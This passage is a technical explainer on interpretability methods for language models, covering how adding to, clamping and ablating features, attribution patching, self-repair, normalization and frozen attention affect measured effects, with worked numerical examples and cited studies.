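The effect of adding to a feature's activation, a, can differ from the feature's contribution to the original output. If the outcome is 2a and the feature is inactive (a = 0), adding 3 raises the outcome by 6, although the feature contributed nothing to the original output. If the outcome instead equals a up to a ceiling of 5, and a is already 5, adding 3 changes nothing, although removing the feature would lower the outcome from 5 to 0. To measure the contribution, the researcher has to subtract the feature's activation on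 that input, which clamps it to zero.

### Very small edits and attribution patching

When the edit is small enough, the curve is nearly straight and its slope is a derivative. For any small displacement δ,

F(h + δ) − F(h) ≈ δ · ∇F(h)

where the gradient ∇F lists how fast the outcome changes with each coordinate of h, with all later layers free to respond. The formula holds for both adding and clamping, which differ only in δ.

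The average effect over many prompts also depends on whether δ and the gradient vary together, as the activation and the attention weight did in the earlier two-input example. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) note in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that the covariance of δ and the gradient is zero when the same δ is added on every prompt, but generally not for ablation.

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, used the gradient to estimate the effects of patching without running every patch:

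estimated change = (other value − current value) × gradient at the current value

For a vector, the products are summed over its coordinates. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the values and gradients for every site, whereas ordinary patching needs a separate run for each patch. Nanda estimates that this makes patching each attention head at each position about 30,000 times faster in GPT-2 XL on a prompt of 100 tokens. In tests on GPT-2 Small, with sentences about who gave a bag to whom, the estimates were good for the outputs of single attention heads but poor for the whole residual stream and the first MLP, where a patch changes a large part of the input to later layers.

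The gradient estimate of a patch's effect can fail when a feature is below a threshold. Let the outcome be max(0, a − 2), with a = 1 and a patched value of 4. Patching raises the outcome from 0 to 2, but the gradient at a = 1 is zero, so the estimated change is (4 − 1) × 0 = 0. In the opposite direction, from 4 to 1, the gradient is 1, so the estimated change is −3, while the true change is −2.

Attention can cause the same problem. If a head gives two tokens scores of 10 and 0, softmax puts nearly all the weight on the first, and the gradient is close to zero. Raising the second score to 12 would give the second token 88 percent of the weight, but the linear estimate of the increase is about 0.05 percentage points.

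AtP*, a 2024 refinement, addresses this saturation of attention. Integrated gradients, another remedy, replaces the gradient at the starting point with the average gradient along the path to the patched value. In the threshold example, the gradient is 0 from 1 to 2 and 1 from 2 to 4, so the average is 2/3 and the estimate is 3 × 2/3 = 2, the true change. Integrated gradients takes more computation because the researcher must evaluate the gradient at several points.

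In 2026, Guo and colleagues tested the plain gradient estimate on SAE features from GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. The estimate closely tracked the effect of small additions. When ablating a single feature had any effect, the estimate predicted the correct sign in 91 to 97 percent of cases. A linear probe fitted to how activations and outputs vary together across prompts predicted the correct sign in only 17 to 35 percent.

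In one of their examples, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature most strongly associated with the answer barely changed that probability. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though the edit was only a quarter as large. The gradient predicted both results closely. The team picked this example after seeing the data, so the figures across models are better evidence. Those figures concern the sign of the effect more than its size, however, and the threshold problem remains for large edits.

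### Measuring which features rise in the generated text

The tests described so far measure one number, which the researcher has to choose in advance. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, 2024) instead reports how steering changes every feature in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) dictionary. The researchers added a feature's decoder vector at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B while the model generated 896 short texts. They then ran the texts back through the model up to the same layer, averaged the activation of each of the 16,384 SAE features, and subtracted the averages for texts generated without steering.

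Adding the decoder vector of a feature for weddings increased the activity of that feature and of one for wedding invitations. Adding the decoder vector of a feature for months instead made the model write digits of years, and it increased the activity of features such as those for the number two and for the last digit of a year. The months feature turned out to be active only on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", where a year often comes next. Its activity depends on the text the model has just read, and its decoder vector affects what the model writes next.

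Chalnev and colleagues describe the month example as cherry-picked, and the feature that rose most in it was very common and had no clear meaning. The measurement also covers 32 generated tokens, so part of the rise may come from the model continuing a number it had already begun.

Later work found related mismatches without repeating this exact experiment. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) separates features that mainly track the input from those that mainly affect the output, and recommends steering with the second kind. In another mismatch, adding the decoder vector of Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's disclaimer feature made disclaimers disappear.

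Chalnev and colleagues also used their measurements to choose new directions. They collected the effects of 50,000 decoder vectors, scaling each until the model's loss rose by 0.5, and fitted a linear map from vectors to effects. They then used this map to build vectors intended to raise one feature and little else. On a score combining relevance and coherence, these vectors averaged 0.36 across nine topics at their best sizes, compared with 0.22 for mean differences and 0.13 for plain decoder vectors. The advantage was smaller on the larger Gemma-2-9B, where they averaged 0.34 against 0.25 for mean differences, and mean differences did better on four of the nine topics.

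## Testing a feature by clamping: what to set and to which value

Clamping can show what the model would have done without the input's contribution to an activation, whereas an additive test leaves that contribution in place. The researcher has to decide how much of the activation to overwrite and which values to use, and both choices affect what the experiment tests.

### What to clamp

Clamping a whole vector tests whether anything at that site matters. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with large pieces, such as the entire residual stream at one layer and token, then testing single heads, neurons or dictionary features. A large effect at the first stage is weak evidence about any one feature, because the clamp replaces all the features there at once.

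Clamping the whole vector also removes the original activation. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* reports that perturbation directions that included the negative of the original activation changed the output more, on average, than directions that did not. The usual control for adding, a random vector of equal length, therefore underestimates the effect of an arbitrary replacement. Replacing the activation with one from an unrelated prompt is a better control.

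Clamping an activation along one direction leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. If the model encodes a property along two directions and only one is clamped, the other still encodes it. A patch along a single direction can also act through a pathway that the model does not normally use.

A researcher who clamps one dictionary feature also has to decide what to do with the reconstruction error. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), the errors account for 1 to 15 percent of the variance in the activations, and the method includes them in its circuits. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* describes a circuit in which removing the error terms completely destroyed the model's performance. Restoring a small group of SAE features in later layers repaired all of the damage, which suggests that the errors mattered because those features depended on them. If the researcher has to drop the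 error, the baseline run should drop it too, so that the comparison isolates the feature's effect.

### Which value to set

Suppose a feature's activation is 2 on the current token, averages 0.1 over a dataset, has a maximum of 10, and is 6 at the same position in a matched prompt. The table shows what each choice adds to the feature's coefficient on this token and on one where the feature is inactive.

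| Clamped value | Change from 2 | Change from 0 | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −2 | 0 | Does the output depend on the feature being active? |
| Dataset mean (0.1) | −1.9 | +0.1 | Does it depend on how this input differs from the average? |
| Matched prompt (6) | +4 | +6 | Does this feature carry the difference between the prompts? |
| 5 times the maximum (50) | +48 | +50 | What can the feature make the model do? |
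| Minus the current value | −4 | 0 | What happens if the feature's contribution changes sign? |

Heimersheim and Nanda point out that zero has no special meaning for an ordinary activation. Suppose one coordinate of an MLP output stays between 9 and 11 on all text, and later layers work properly only when it is near 10. Setting it to zero could ruin the model's output even though the coordinate barely distinguishes one input from another. Using the mean instead removes only the variation.

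Clamping an activation to its mean can give misleading results when the activation has two typical values. If it is 0 on half of the inputs and 10 on the other half, the mean is 5, a value that never occurs. A later unit that switches on above 4 would then be on for every input.

For a sparse dictionary feature, zero is the usual value. If a feature has an activation of 5 on one token in a thousand and 0 on the rest, its mean is 0.005, so zero ablation and mean ablation are almost the same edit.

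Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, require that the value in a "total ablation" contain no information about the input. Zero and the dataset mean meet this requirement, but minus the current value does not, because activations of 1 and 3 become −1 and −3, which still distinguish the inputs. They measure a component's importance against the best performance the model could have achieved without it. By that standard, zeroing the coordinate that stays near 10 would overstate its importance.

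As in the Colosseum example, a value from a matched prompt tests only the property that differs between the prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda use the sentence "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". Patching in activations from a version with other names but the same structure shows where the model represents the names. Patching in activations from a version where the second "John" is replaced by "Mary" traces the information about who receives the milk. A site with no effect in one of these experiments may still matter in the other.

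Clamping a feature to a multiple of its maximum activation shows what the feature can do. Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active on functions that perform addition. They clamped it to five times its maximum while the model evaluated a function that multiplies 1 by 2. The model output 3 and described the function as returning a sum. The feature can therefore override the code in the prompt, but the experiment does not measure how much the feature contributes when the model processes code that does add.

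Negative values are harder to interpret. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* cautions that negative amounts of a feature are probably less meaningful to a model. Negative values can still have coherent effects, however. When Templeton and colleagues clamped the code-error feature to minus five times its maximum on a prompt that ended with an extra Python input marker, the model rewrote the faulty function without the bug. They note that this result was sensitive to the details of the prompt.

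Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of features while Claude 3.5 Haiku computed 36 + 59. Reversing the features for the final digit 6 made the model answer 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the ones place. By the same logic, reversing the features for the final digit 9 should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. The experiment shows that the digit features affect the answer. The exact wrong answers are weaker evidence about how the model adds, because reversing a feature is not the same as removing it.

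### Necessity and sufficiency

Patching requires a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, on which it does not. Researchers can write a corrupted value into the clean run to test whether the clean value is necessary to maintain the behaviour, or write a clean value into the corrupted run to test whether that value is sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda call these noising and denoising, although neither has to involve random noise.

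The two tests disagree when a network has redundant pathways. Suppose activations A and B are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the behaviour appears when the outcome is 1.

| Outcome | Clean run | Clean run with corrupted A | Corrupted run | Corrupted run with clean A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Activation A is sufficient but not necessary in an "A or B" circuit, because B alone keeps the outcome at 1, whereas A is necessary but not sufficient in an "A and B" circuit. A researcher who ran only the necessity test on the "A or B" circuit would conclude that neither activation mattered. Patching both into the clean run at once makes the outcome fall to 0, which reveals the redundancy.

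Both tests shift A by the same amount in opposite directions, −1 in one and +1 in the other, but B keeps its clean value in one test and its corrupted value in the other. If the outcome were simply A + B, the two effects would be equal and opposite.

A component can be sufficient to restore an answer without being the whole circuit that produces it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit for "Prize". Writing the neuron's clean value into a corrupted run restores the answer, because that value already reflects the head's output and both words. This sufficiency test finds only the neuron, whereas the necessity test finds every part of the circuit.

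### How the corrupted run and the metric affect the result

A 2022 study of factual recall created its corrupted run by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared this method with replacing the subject with a similar one, for example changing "The Eiffel Tower" to "The Colosseum". They used 145 pairs of factual prompts and restored the clean activations in GPT-2 XL five adjacent MLP layers at a time.

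With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, in line with the earlier study's claim that early-middle MLP layers recall facts. The peak was barely noticeable with replaced tokens. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. For some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, replacing tokens gave the more concentrated effect.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's mechanisms as well as removing information. They examined an attention head in GPT-2 Small that normally helps on sentences like the one about John and Mary by detecting the repeated name. With noise, the head seemed to hurt performance, and its usual attention pattern largely disappeared. They describe this evidence as tentative.

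The choice of metric also changed the conclusions. Two heads in this circuit are known to lower the correct answer's logit. With replaced tokens, measuring the logit difference revealed both heads, but measuring probability revealed only one. If the corrupted run has already pushed the correct answer's probability close to zero, such a head can hardly lower it further, but it can still lower the logit.

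Zhang and Nanda recommended replacing tokens and measuring the logit difference. By 2024, according to Heimersheim and Nanda, researchers rarely used the noise method, partly because the model could still answer correctly if the noise was slightly weaker. Recent experiments with dictionary features often use no corrupted prompt. Ameisen and colleagues, for example, multiply a feature's activation by a chosen factor, so the result depends partly on that choice.

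### Clamping to zero is a conditional edit

Clamping a feature to zero changes only the tokens where the feature is active. Suppose a feature with decoder vector d has an activation of 4 on 1 percent of tokens and 0 on the rest. Subtracting 4d at every token matches the clamp on that 1 percent, but it also changes the coefficient on d from 0 to −4 on the other 99 percent.

Clamping a feature to zero therefore changes nothing on text where the feature is never active. Subtraction can change the output on such text, so a researcher who uses it needs to test it on unrelated text. A researcher who uses the zero clamp needs to count how many test prompts activate the feature. If only 5 in 100 do, the average effect over all the prompts is a twentieth of the average effect on those five.

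Conditional edits depend on the encoder to find the right tokens, and it can miss some of them. Ameisen and colleagues describe feature absorption, in which specific features take over cases from a general one, leaving, for example, a feature for "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles". Clamping that feature to zero would leave a sentence about New York unchanged. The encoder can also select too many tokens. The Golden Gate Bridge feature that Templeton and colleagues studied is weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks, so clamping it to zero would slightly change text about those too.

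A conditional edit can still have side effects where the feature is active. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* distinguishes effects that vary between contexts from changes that spread to unrelated features. It tries to predict both from statistics computed before the edit, in four models ranging from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-8B.

Clamping a feature to any fixed value other than zero changes the activations even where the feature is inactive. A negative clamp may or may not do this, depending on its units. Templeton and colleagues give clamp values as multiples of the feature's maximum activation, while Ameisen and colleagues use multiples of its current activation. For a feature with a maximum of 10 and a current activation of 2, "−5" means −50 in the first case and −10 in the second. Where the feature is inactive, the first clamp still sets it to −50,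 while the second does nothing.

Unwanted effects can appear at factors that researchers commonly use. Anthropic's *Appendix to Evaluating Feature Steering* covers factors from −5 to 5. Steering with a feature for neutrality and impartiality lowered the model's overall bias score, but it also lowered the model's accuracy on BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal social bias. Reporting only the bias score would have hidden the drop in accuracy.

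### Why experiments need exaggerated values

Templeton and colleagues typically clamped features to between −10 and 10 times their maximum activation. They usually had to use values outside the range observed in text to get interesting results, and the value needed varied by feature. At extremes such as ±100 times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

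They also compared clamping with adding a mean-difference vector, which they built from a few examples and scaled by hand. They chose seven cases in which feature clamping had already worked. The added vector was about as effective in two cases and had no useful effect in the other five. This is not evidence that clamping works better than adding, because the comparison changed the direction as well as the type of edit and included only cases where clamping had succeeded.

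Ameisen and colleagues found that clamping features to zero was often not enough to change the model's predictions meaningfully, so they used negative multiples of the original activation. When they introduced a feature that was inactive on a prompt, they often set it well above its typical activation. They call their choice of values "somewhat ad-hoc".

Both teams suspect that their edits change only part of a mechanism. Templeton and colleagues note that a feature would normally be active together with several related features, which their clamp does not change. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the edit is incomplete even when a feature plays the role they expect.

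A small example shows how this would produce a need for exaggerated values. Suppose the correct answer leads its rival by 6 logits and three features contribute 2 each. Clamping one feature to zero reduces the lead to 4, so the answer stays the same. Multiplying its activation by −1 reduces the lead to 2, and the answer changes only when the factor is below −2. Clamping all three features to zero removes the lead entirely. If the response is linear and one feature carries a fraction p of the signal, the factor that cancels the whole signal is

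M = 1 − 1/p

A feature that carries half of the signal needs a factor of −1, and one that carries a sixth needs −5.

Researchers also need large values partly because of the outcome they measure. In this example, clamping one feature to zero lowers the logit difference by 2, but a researcher who looks only at the model's top answer would record no effect.

There is evidence that dictionaries split concepts across features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. In their largest dictionary, almost half of the "during" features were active on only one prompt. In the acronym experiment with the 18-layer model, the group of features for saying a word with "A" as its second letter contained one feature, while the group for "D" as the first letter contained six. Multiplying the "A" feature by −1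 had only a minor effect on the output, while multiplying it by −5 had a noticeable one. This fits the explanation, but the "A" feature also acts indirectly, through the features for saying "DA", so the number of features is not the only difference.

However, features that look alike do not always contribute to the same mechanism. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a set of preliminary notes, describes two features that were active on a question about the colour of grass. Both respond to the word "green" and promote words related to green. Inhibiting one changed the answer to "Red", while inhibiting the other left it unchanged. When the question was about the hexadecimal code for green, negative steering on the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue. A researcher who kept increasing the factor on the second feature until the answer about grass changed could wrongly conclude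 that it made a small contribution to the same mechanism as the first, when it belonged to a different one.

Exaggerated values may also offset compensation by the rest of the network. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup components compensated for about 70 percent of a lost effect. In that case, clamping a feature to zero would show only about 30 percent of its effect, even if the feature captured the whole mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues' method also limits an edit's effect, because it holds attention patterns fixed and clamps the MLP outputs in the edited range of layers.

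Clamping related features one at a time and then together would more directly test the explanation that each feature is only part of the mechanism. If it is, clamping the whole group to zero should have a larger effect than clamping any one feature, and changing the answer should take a less extreme factor for the group. For a single feature, the researcher can plot the logit difference as the factor falls from 1 through 0 to −5. If the feature contributes linearly, the plot is a straight line and the effect at −1 is twice the effect at 0. If the logit difference doesn't change until the factor reaches −5, a later layer may have a threshold, or the edit may be disrupting the model generally. Repeating the sweep on an unrelated active feature, with displacements of the same length, helps distinguish these two possibilities.

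## What later layers do after the edit, and what to freeze

Suppose an outcome Y is the sum of two activations, A and B, and B depends on A:

Y = A + B, with B = −0.6A

Raising A by 1 lowers B by 0.6, so Y rises by 0.4, which is the total effect. If the researcher freezes B at its baseline value, Y rises by 1, which is the direct effect. Adding 1 to an A of 5 gives the same result as clamping it to 6, as with any single-site edit.

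Comparisons between experiments need to account for what each one froze. If one team adds 1 to A and lets B respond, while another clamps A to 6 and freezes B, the first will report an effect of 0.4 and the second an effect of 1.0. The difference comes entirely from freezing B, not from clamping A instead of adding to it.

In a transformer, three kinds of response to the edit correspond to B: later components offset the edit, normalization rescales the whole vector, and attention patterns shift.

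### Later components that offset the edit

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured the total and direct effects of every layer in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer language model. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured the total effect by replacing a layer's output at the last token with its output on other prompts and recording the change in the logit of the model's top answer. They calculated the direct effect by applying the model's final linear map to the layer's output alone, with the normalization factor held at its baseline value.

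They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because removing a layer's output should also harm the later layers that use it. On most prompts and in most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct one.

To find out why, they remeasured the direct effect of every later layer after the ablation. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 raise the answer's logit more than before, while the other attention layers barely changed. Several late MLPs that had lowered this logit in the unedited run now lowered it less. At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. At layer 23, a linear fit of the later response to the layer's direct effect explained 92 percent of the variance, and almost all of that response came from the MLPs.

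Dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, cannot explain this redundancy in Chinchilla 7B, because the model was trained without dropout. Researchers had suspected that dropout teaches models to be redundant in this way.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same response to smaller edits on ordinary text. They ablated single attention heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training data, replacing each head's output with one from unrelated text. They then computed

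self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. In the example with A and B, clamping A from 5 to 0 lowers Y by 2 instead of 5, so self-repair is 3.

Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair. It was usually partial and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's contribution, so ablating a helpful head raised the correct logit. One head in Pythia-410M contributed substantially on some tokens, but the size of its contribution hardly predicted the effect of ablating it. A researcher therefore can't recover a head's direct effect by dividing its ablation effect by 0.3 or any other constant.

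A few neurons often accounted for much of the offsetting. In Llama-7B, the neuron that responded most made up for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40 percent of cases. In Pythia-160M, most of these neurons were already lowering the correct logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterwards. They also differed between prompts, and no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16 percent of tokens. Because the relevant neurons are not known in advance, a researcher who wants to remove this response from the measurement would have to freeze the whole MLP output.

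### Normalization rescales the whole vector

Before each layer and before the final map to logits, normalization divides the residual stream vector by a number proportional to its length. An edit that changes the length therefore also changes the strength of everything else in the vector. Suppose the stream has length 100 and a researcher adds a perpendicular vector of length 75. The new length is 125, so every feature already there reaches the next layer at 80 percent of its former strength.

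Ablation tends to have the opposite effect. A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter and strengthens what remains. For a head in the last layer, Rushing and Nanda write the change in the correct logit as

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

where S and S′ are the divisors before and after the ablation. Suppose the logit is 15, the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The change is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so more than half of the loss has disappeared without any other component responding. If S/S′ is 1.04, the logit rises by 0.08.

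They measured this ratio for one head in Pythia-160M, on the 2 percent of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The divisor shrank on 91 percent of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with a value from other text, on 99 percent when they replaced it with the mean, and on all of them when they replaced it with zero. Another head was in the model's last attention layer, so only normalization could change in response to the edit. Zeroing that head sometimes raised the correct logit.

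Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that, across many layers, normalization could account for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average. They also give about 30 percent as an upper figure for normalization's share of self-repair, which is a different quantity.

The choice of outcome measure affects how much of the ablation's effect normalization seems to offset. The final normalization multiplies all logits by the same factor, apart from bias terms. If a rival token has a logit of 12 in the example above, the correct token leads by 3. With the divisor frozen, the ablation reduces that lead to 2.5. If the divisor is allowed to change, S/S′ is 1.02 and the lead is 2.5 × 1.02 = 2.55. Normalization therefore offsets 0.29 of the 0.5 loss in the correct token's logit, but only 0.05 of the 0.5 loss in its lead. Rescaling at the end can't change which token ranks first, but rescaling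 before an earlier layer can, because that layer's response is nonlinear.

To freeze normalization, the researcher records the divisors in the unedited run and reuses them in the edited one. This removes the effect of rescaling from the measurement but still lets heads and MLPs respond to the edit. To check the code, the researcher can replay the recorded divisors on the unedited prompt, which should change nothing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ran this check on GPT-2 Small, and the logits matched the originals to within 0.001.

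### Repair, or a response that was already there

A later component can offset an ablation of A in two ways. It may always oppose A, as in B = −0.6A, so that removing A also removes the opposition, or it may be a backup that does nothing until A drops too low. Suppose A is 5 before the ablation, and the backup contributes 3 when A is below 1 and 0 otherwise. The table gives the change in Y.

| Edit | B frozen | B always opposes A | B is a backup |
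|---|---|---|---|
| Clamp A to 0 | −5 | −2 | −2 |
| Add 1 to A | +1 | +0.4 | +1 |

Clamping to zero gives the same total effect in both circuits, so ablation alone can't distinguish them. Adding 1 to A or clamping it to 6 can distinguish them.

In a related additive test, Rushing and Nanda scaled a head's output and added it to the residual stream that the same head was about to read. The direct effect of some heads then fell in proportion to the amount added. Nothing had been removed from the network, so these heads were not repairing damage.

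Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) give more evidence for constant opposition in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They asked versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral whether simple statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the answer. They clamped these neurons to several values between their activations on a true statement and on a matching false one. At each value, they measured the contribution of later units, such as neurons and attention output channels, to the answer.

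A later unit acting as a backup would keep its contribution flat until the signal fell far enough, then raise it, whereas the contribution of a unit with a fixed connection to the edited neurons would follow a straight line. Of the 81 later units that the edit could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, with 52 opposing the edited neurons and 16 reinforcing them. The team fitted each line at three clamp values and tested it at two intermediate ones, where the lines explained between 65 and 91 percent of the variance, depending on the model. If the connections are fixed, an ablation removes opposition that was already present in the unedited run.

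Normalization seems to play only a small part in the same experiments. Ahmad and colleagues attribute to it at most 4.5 percent of the responses they checked. This does not directly contradict the earlier figure of 30 percent, because they measured a difference between logits, in which most of the rescaling cancels. They also replaced activations with values from the opposite kind of statement, which does not necessarily shorten the stream.

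*Conditional Co-Ablation* froze normalization to test whether it creates the backup signal. The paper studies heads in GPT-2 Small that copy the right name in sentences like the one about John and Mary, along with the known backups for those heads. It ablated the main heads and scored how well the responses of the remaining heads identified the backups, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.941 when normalization could adjust to the ablation and 0.983 when its divisors were frozen, so normalization was adding noise to the backup signal rather than creating it.

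These results suggest that normalization explains part of the apparent repair of single logits, while heads and neurons produce a separate response. It is less certain whether that response should be called "repair". *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that layers correct earlier ones several times on nearly all tokens in ordinary runs, which fits with constant opposition. However, Ahmad and colleagues studied one true-or-false task at one token, and they selected later units whose weights promote or suppress words about truth. The straight-line relationships they found also hold only between the two natural values, and the response levels off beyond them. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed a straight line, so the other three may behave differently.

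Their account also shows why ablation to zero can give confusing results. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on the matching false one. On the true statement, clamping it to zero moves it past its value for "false", so the opposing units start to push towards "true". On the false statement, the same clamp strengthens the original signal by moving the neuron further from its value for "true", so the opposing units push harder against "false". An average over both statements would mix the effect of reversing the signal with the effect of strengthening it.

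### Attention patterns that shift

An edit at one token can change how strongly later tokens attend to it. Suppose an attention head gives two tokens equal scores, so each has a weight of 0.5. The token to be edited has value 2 and the other has value 0, so the head's output is 0.5 × 2 = 1. The edit raises the token's value to 3 and its attention score by 1, which increases its weight to 0.73.

With the attention pattern frozen, the output becomes 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, an increase of 0.5. With the pattern free, it becomes 0.73 × 3 = 2.19, an increase of 1.19. Freezing the pattern removes 0.69 from the measured effect. Of this, 0.46 comes from reading the old value with a larger weight, and 0.23 appears only because the value and the weight rise together. Neither change alone produces that 0.23, so effects measured with different things frozen do not generally add up to the total.

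Freezing attention patterns is harmless when the question is what information a head moves, but it can hide the whole mechanism when the question is why the head attends where it does. Ameisen and colleagues give an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which the prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", and the model completes it with "Sally". With attention frozen, their analysis shows only that information travels from the earlier "Sally" to the end of the prompt, not how the model found the right word to copy. They suspect that freezing also explains why "National" seemed to have so little influence in their acronym prompt.

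Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, returned to the "Sally" prompt with attention free to change. They selected between 3 and 10 percent of the model's heads and edited features for the name of an aunt or uncle on the "Sally" token. The edit affected only how those heads' attention scores were calculated. As they lowered the features' activations, the model stopped answering "Sally" and began to predict generic names for aunts. If they had frozen the selected heads' attention patterns, the same edit would have had no effect.

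Freezing the other heads had the opposite effect, and Kamath and colleagues then needed to edit fewer than half as many heads to change the answer by the same amount. They suggest that without freezing, a later head attends to the name when an edited head stops doing so, but they leave a detailed test for future work. Attention patterns can therefore carry both an edit's effect and the response that offsets it, so finding out whether freezing them raises or lowers the measured effect requires running the experiment with and without freezing.

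### What remains when everything later is frozen

If the researcher freezes every later component and the final divisor, the edit can reach the logits only by staying in the residual stream. McGrath and colleagues show that the change in the logits is then

displacement × final linear map ÷ divisor

The unedited run and the model's weights determine the answer, so no second run is needed. This calculation usefully describes one path through the network, but it doesn't test how the later layers use the edited activation.

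The formula also shows that, under full freezing, the effect on any one prompt is exactly proportional to the displacement, so adding and clamping have the same effect per unit of displacement. Their average effects over many prompts can still differ if a clamp's displacement varies with the divisor, as it did with the attention weight in the earlier example.

Freezing can also combine values that never occur together. In the opening example, Y is always 0.4A in the intact network, so Y is negative only when A is. Clamping A from 5 to 0 with B frozen at −3 gives Y = −3. The resulting change in Y, −5, is the correct direct effect of A on Y, but it would be a poor prediction of what the network does when A is absent. The total effect of −2 is the right prediction for that case, because B is recomputed after A is clamped.

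### Comparing a model with its transcoder replacement

Researchers also freeze parts of some models they use to predict the effects of edits. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a "local replacement model", in which transcoder features replace the MLPs. They freeze attention patterns and normalization divisors at their values from the original run, and add the transcoder's reconstruction errors from that run back as constants. Without an edit, the replacement therefore matches the original model exactly. Comparing how the two respond to an edit can show whether they compute in the same way.

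The team tested this on their 18-layer model by making the same perturbation at a single token in the original and replacement models, then comparing the displacements at each later layer. They froze attention patterns in the original as well, so a shift in attention could not cause a mismatch. They tried adding a feature's encoder vector to the residual stream, adding a random vector, and changing a feature in an earlier layer. They consider changing an earlier feature the most natural of the three. Random vectors may fall in directions that the model hardly uses, and the replacement is most sensitive to encoder vectors' directions.

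One layer after the perturbation, the two displacements had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. A more detailed breakdown for the largest dictionary puts the cosine between 0.6 and 0.8. If the error is divided by the squared length of the original model's displacement, the two figures are related by

error = 1 + g² − 2gc

where c is the cosine and g is the length of the replacement's displacement relative to the original's. With c = 0.8 and g = 1, the error is 0.4. The averages are therefore about what one would expect if the replacement got the size of the change roughly right but its direction somewhat wrong.

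The mismatch grew over the following layers. The direction of the change became less accurate gradually, at a similar rate for dictionaries of different sizes. Its magnitude became inaccurate much faster, especially with larger dictionaries. In the formula, a displacement three times the correct length gives an error of 5.2 even if the cosine is still 0.8.

Ameisen and colleagues suspect that normalization is the reason. When a perturbation lengthens the residual stream vector, the original model divides by a larger number at each later layer, while the replacement model keeps dividing by the number from before the perturbation. This would explain why the replacement model predicts the size of the change less accurately than its direction. One could test this directly by freezing the divisors in the original model too and checking whether the sizes then agree.

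Frozen divisors are probably not the whole explanation. The replacement model also freezes its reconstruction errors, while the corresponding part of the original model's activations can change in response to the edit. The transcoder features may also respond differently from the MLPs they replace, even to tiny changes. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined this one layer at a time in six transcoders for Gemma 3 models, by comparing how small changes in the input affect the output. In late layers, the transcoders' responses had a cosine similarity to those of the original MLPs that was 0.1 to 0.2 lower than a sparse selection of the MLPs' own neurons achieved. These were not cross-layer transcoders, so the gap may be a different size in the 18-layer model.

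The growing mismatch limits how far ahead a replacement model can predict an edit's effect. Ameisen and colleagues found better agreement for individual pairs of features, with a rank correlation of 0.72 between predicted influence and the effect of ablation, though those edits covered several layers. Predictions about outcomes many layers after the edit need checking in the original model. That check should include a run in which attention patterns and normalization are free to respond, because the comparison froze attention in both models and so doesn't measure errors that appear when attention can shift.

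## Editing a feature in several layers without counting its effect twice

A feature in a cross-layer transcoder writes to many layers, so changing its write to only one layer tests only part of what the feature does. Ameisen and colleagues warn, however, that adding the feature's decoder vectors at every layer as the model runs can count part of the effect twice.

The effect is counted twice because the transcoder learns to reconstruct MLP outputs from unedited runs, where layer 3's output already includes its response to layer 2. When the researcher adds the feature's write to layer 2, layer 3 responds by itself. Adding the feature's write to layer 3 then supplies the same response again.

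### A feature that writes to two layers

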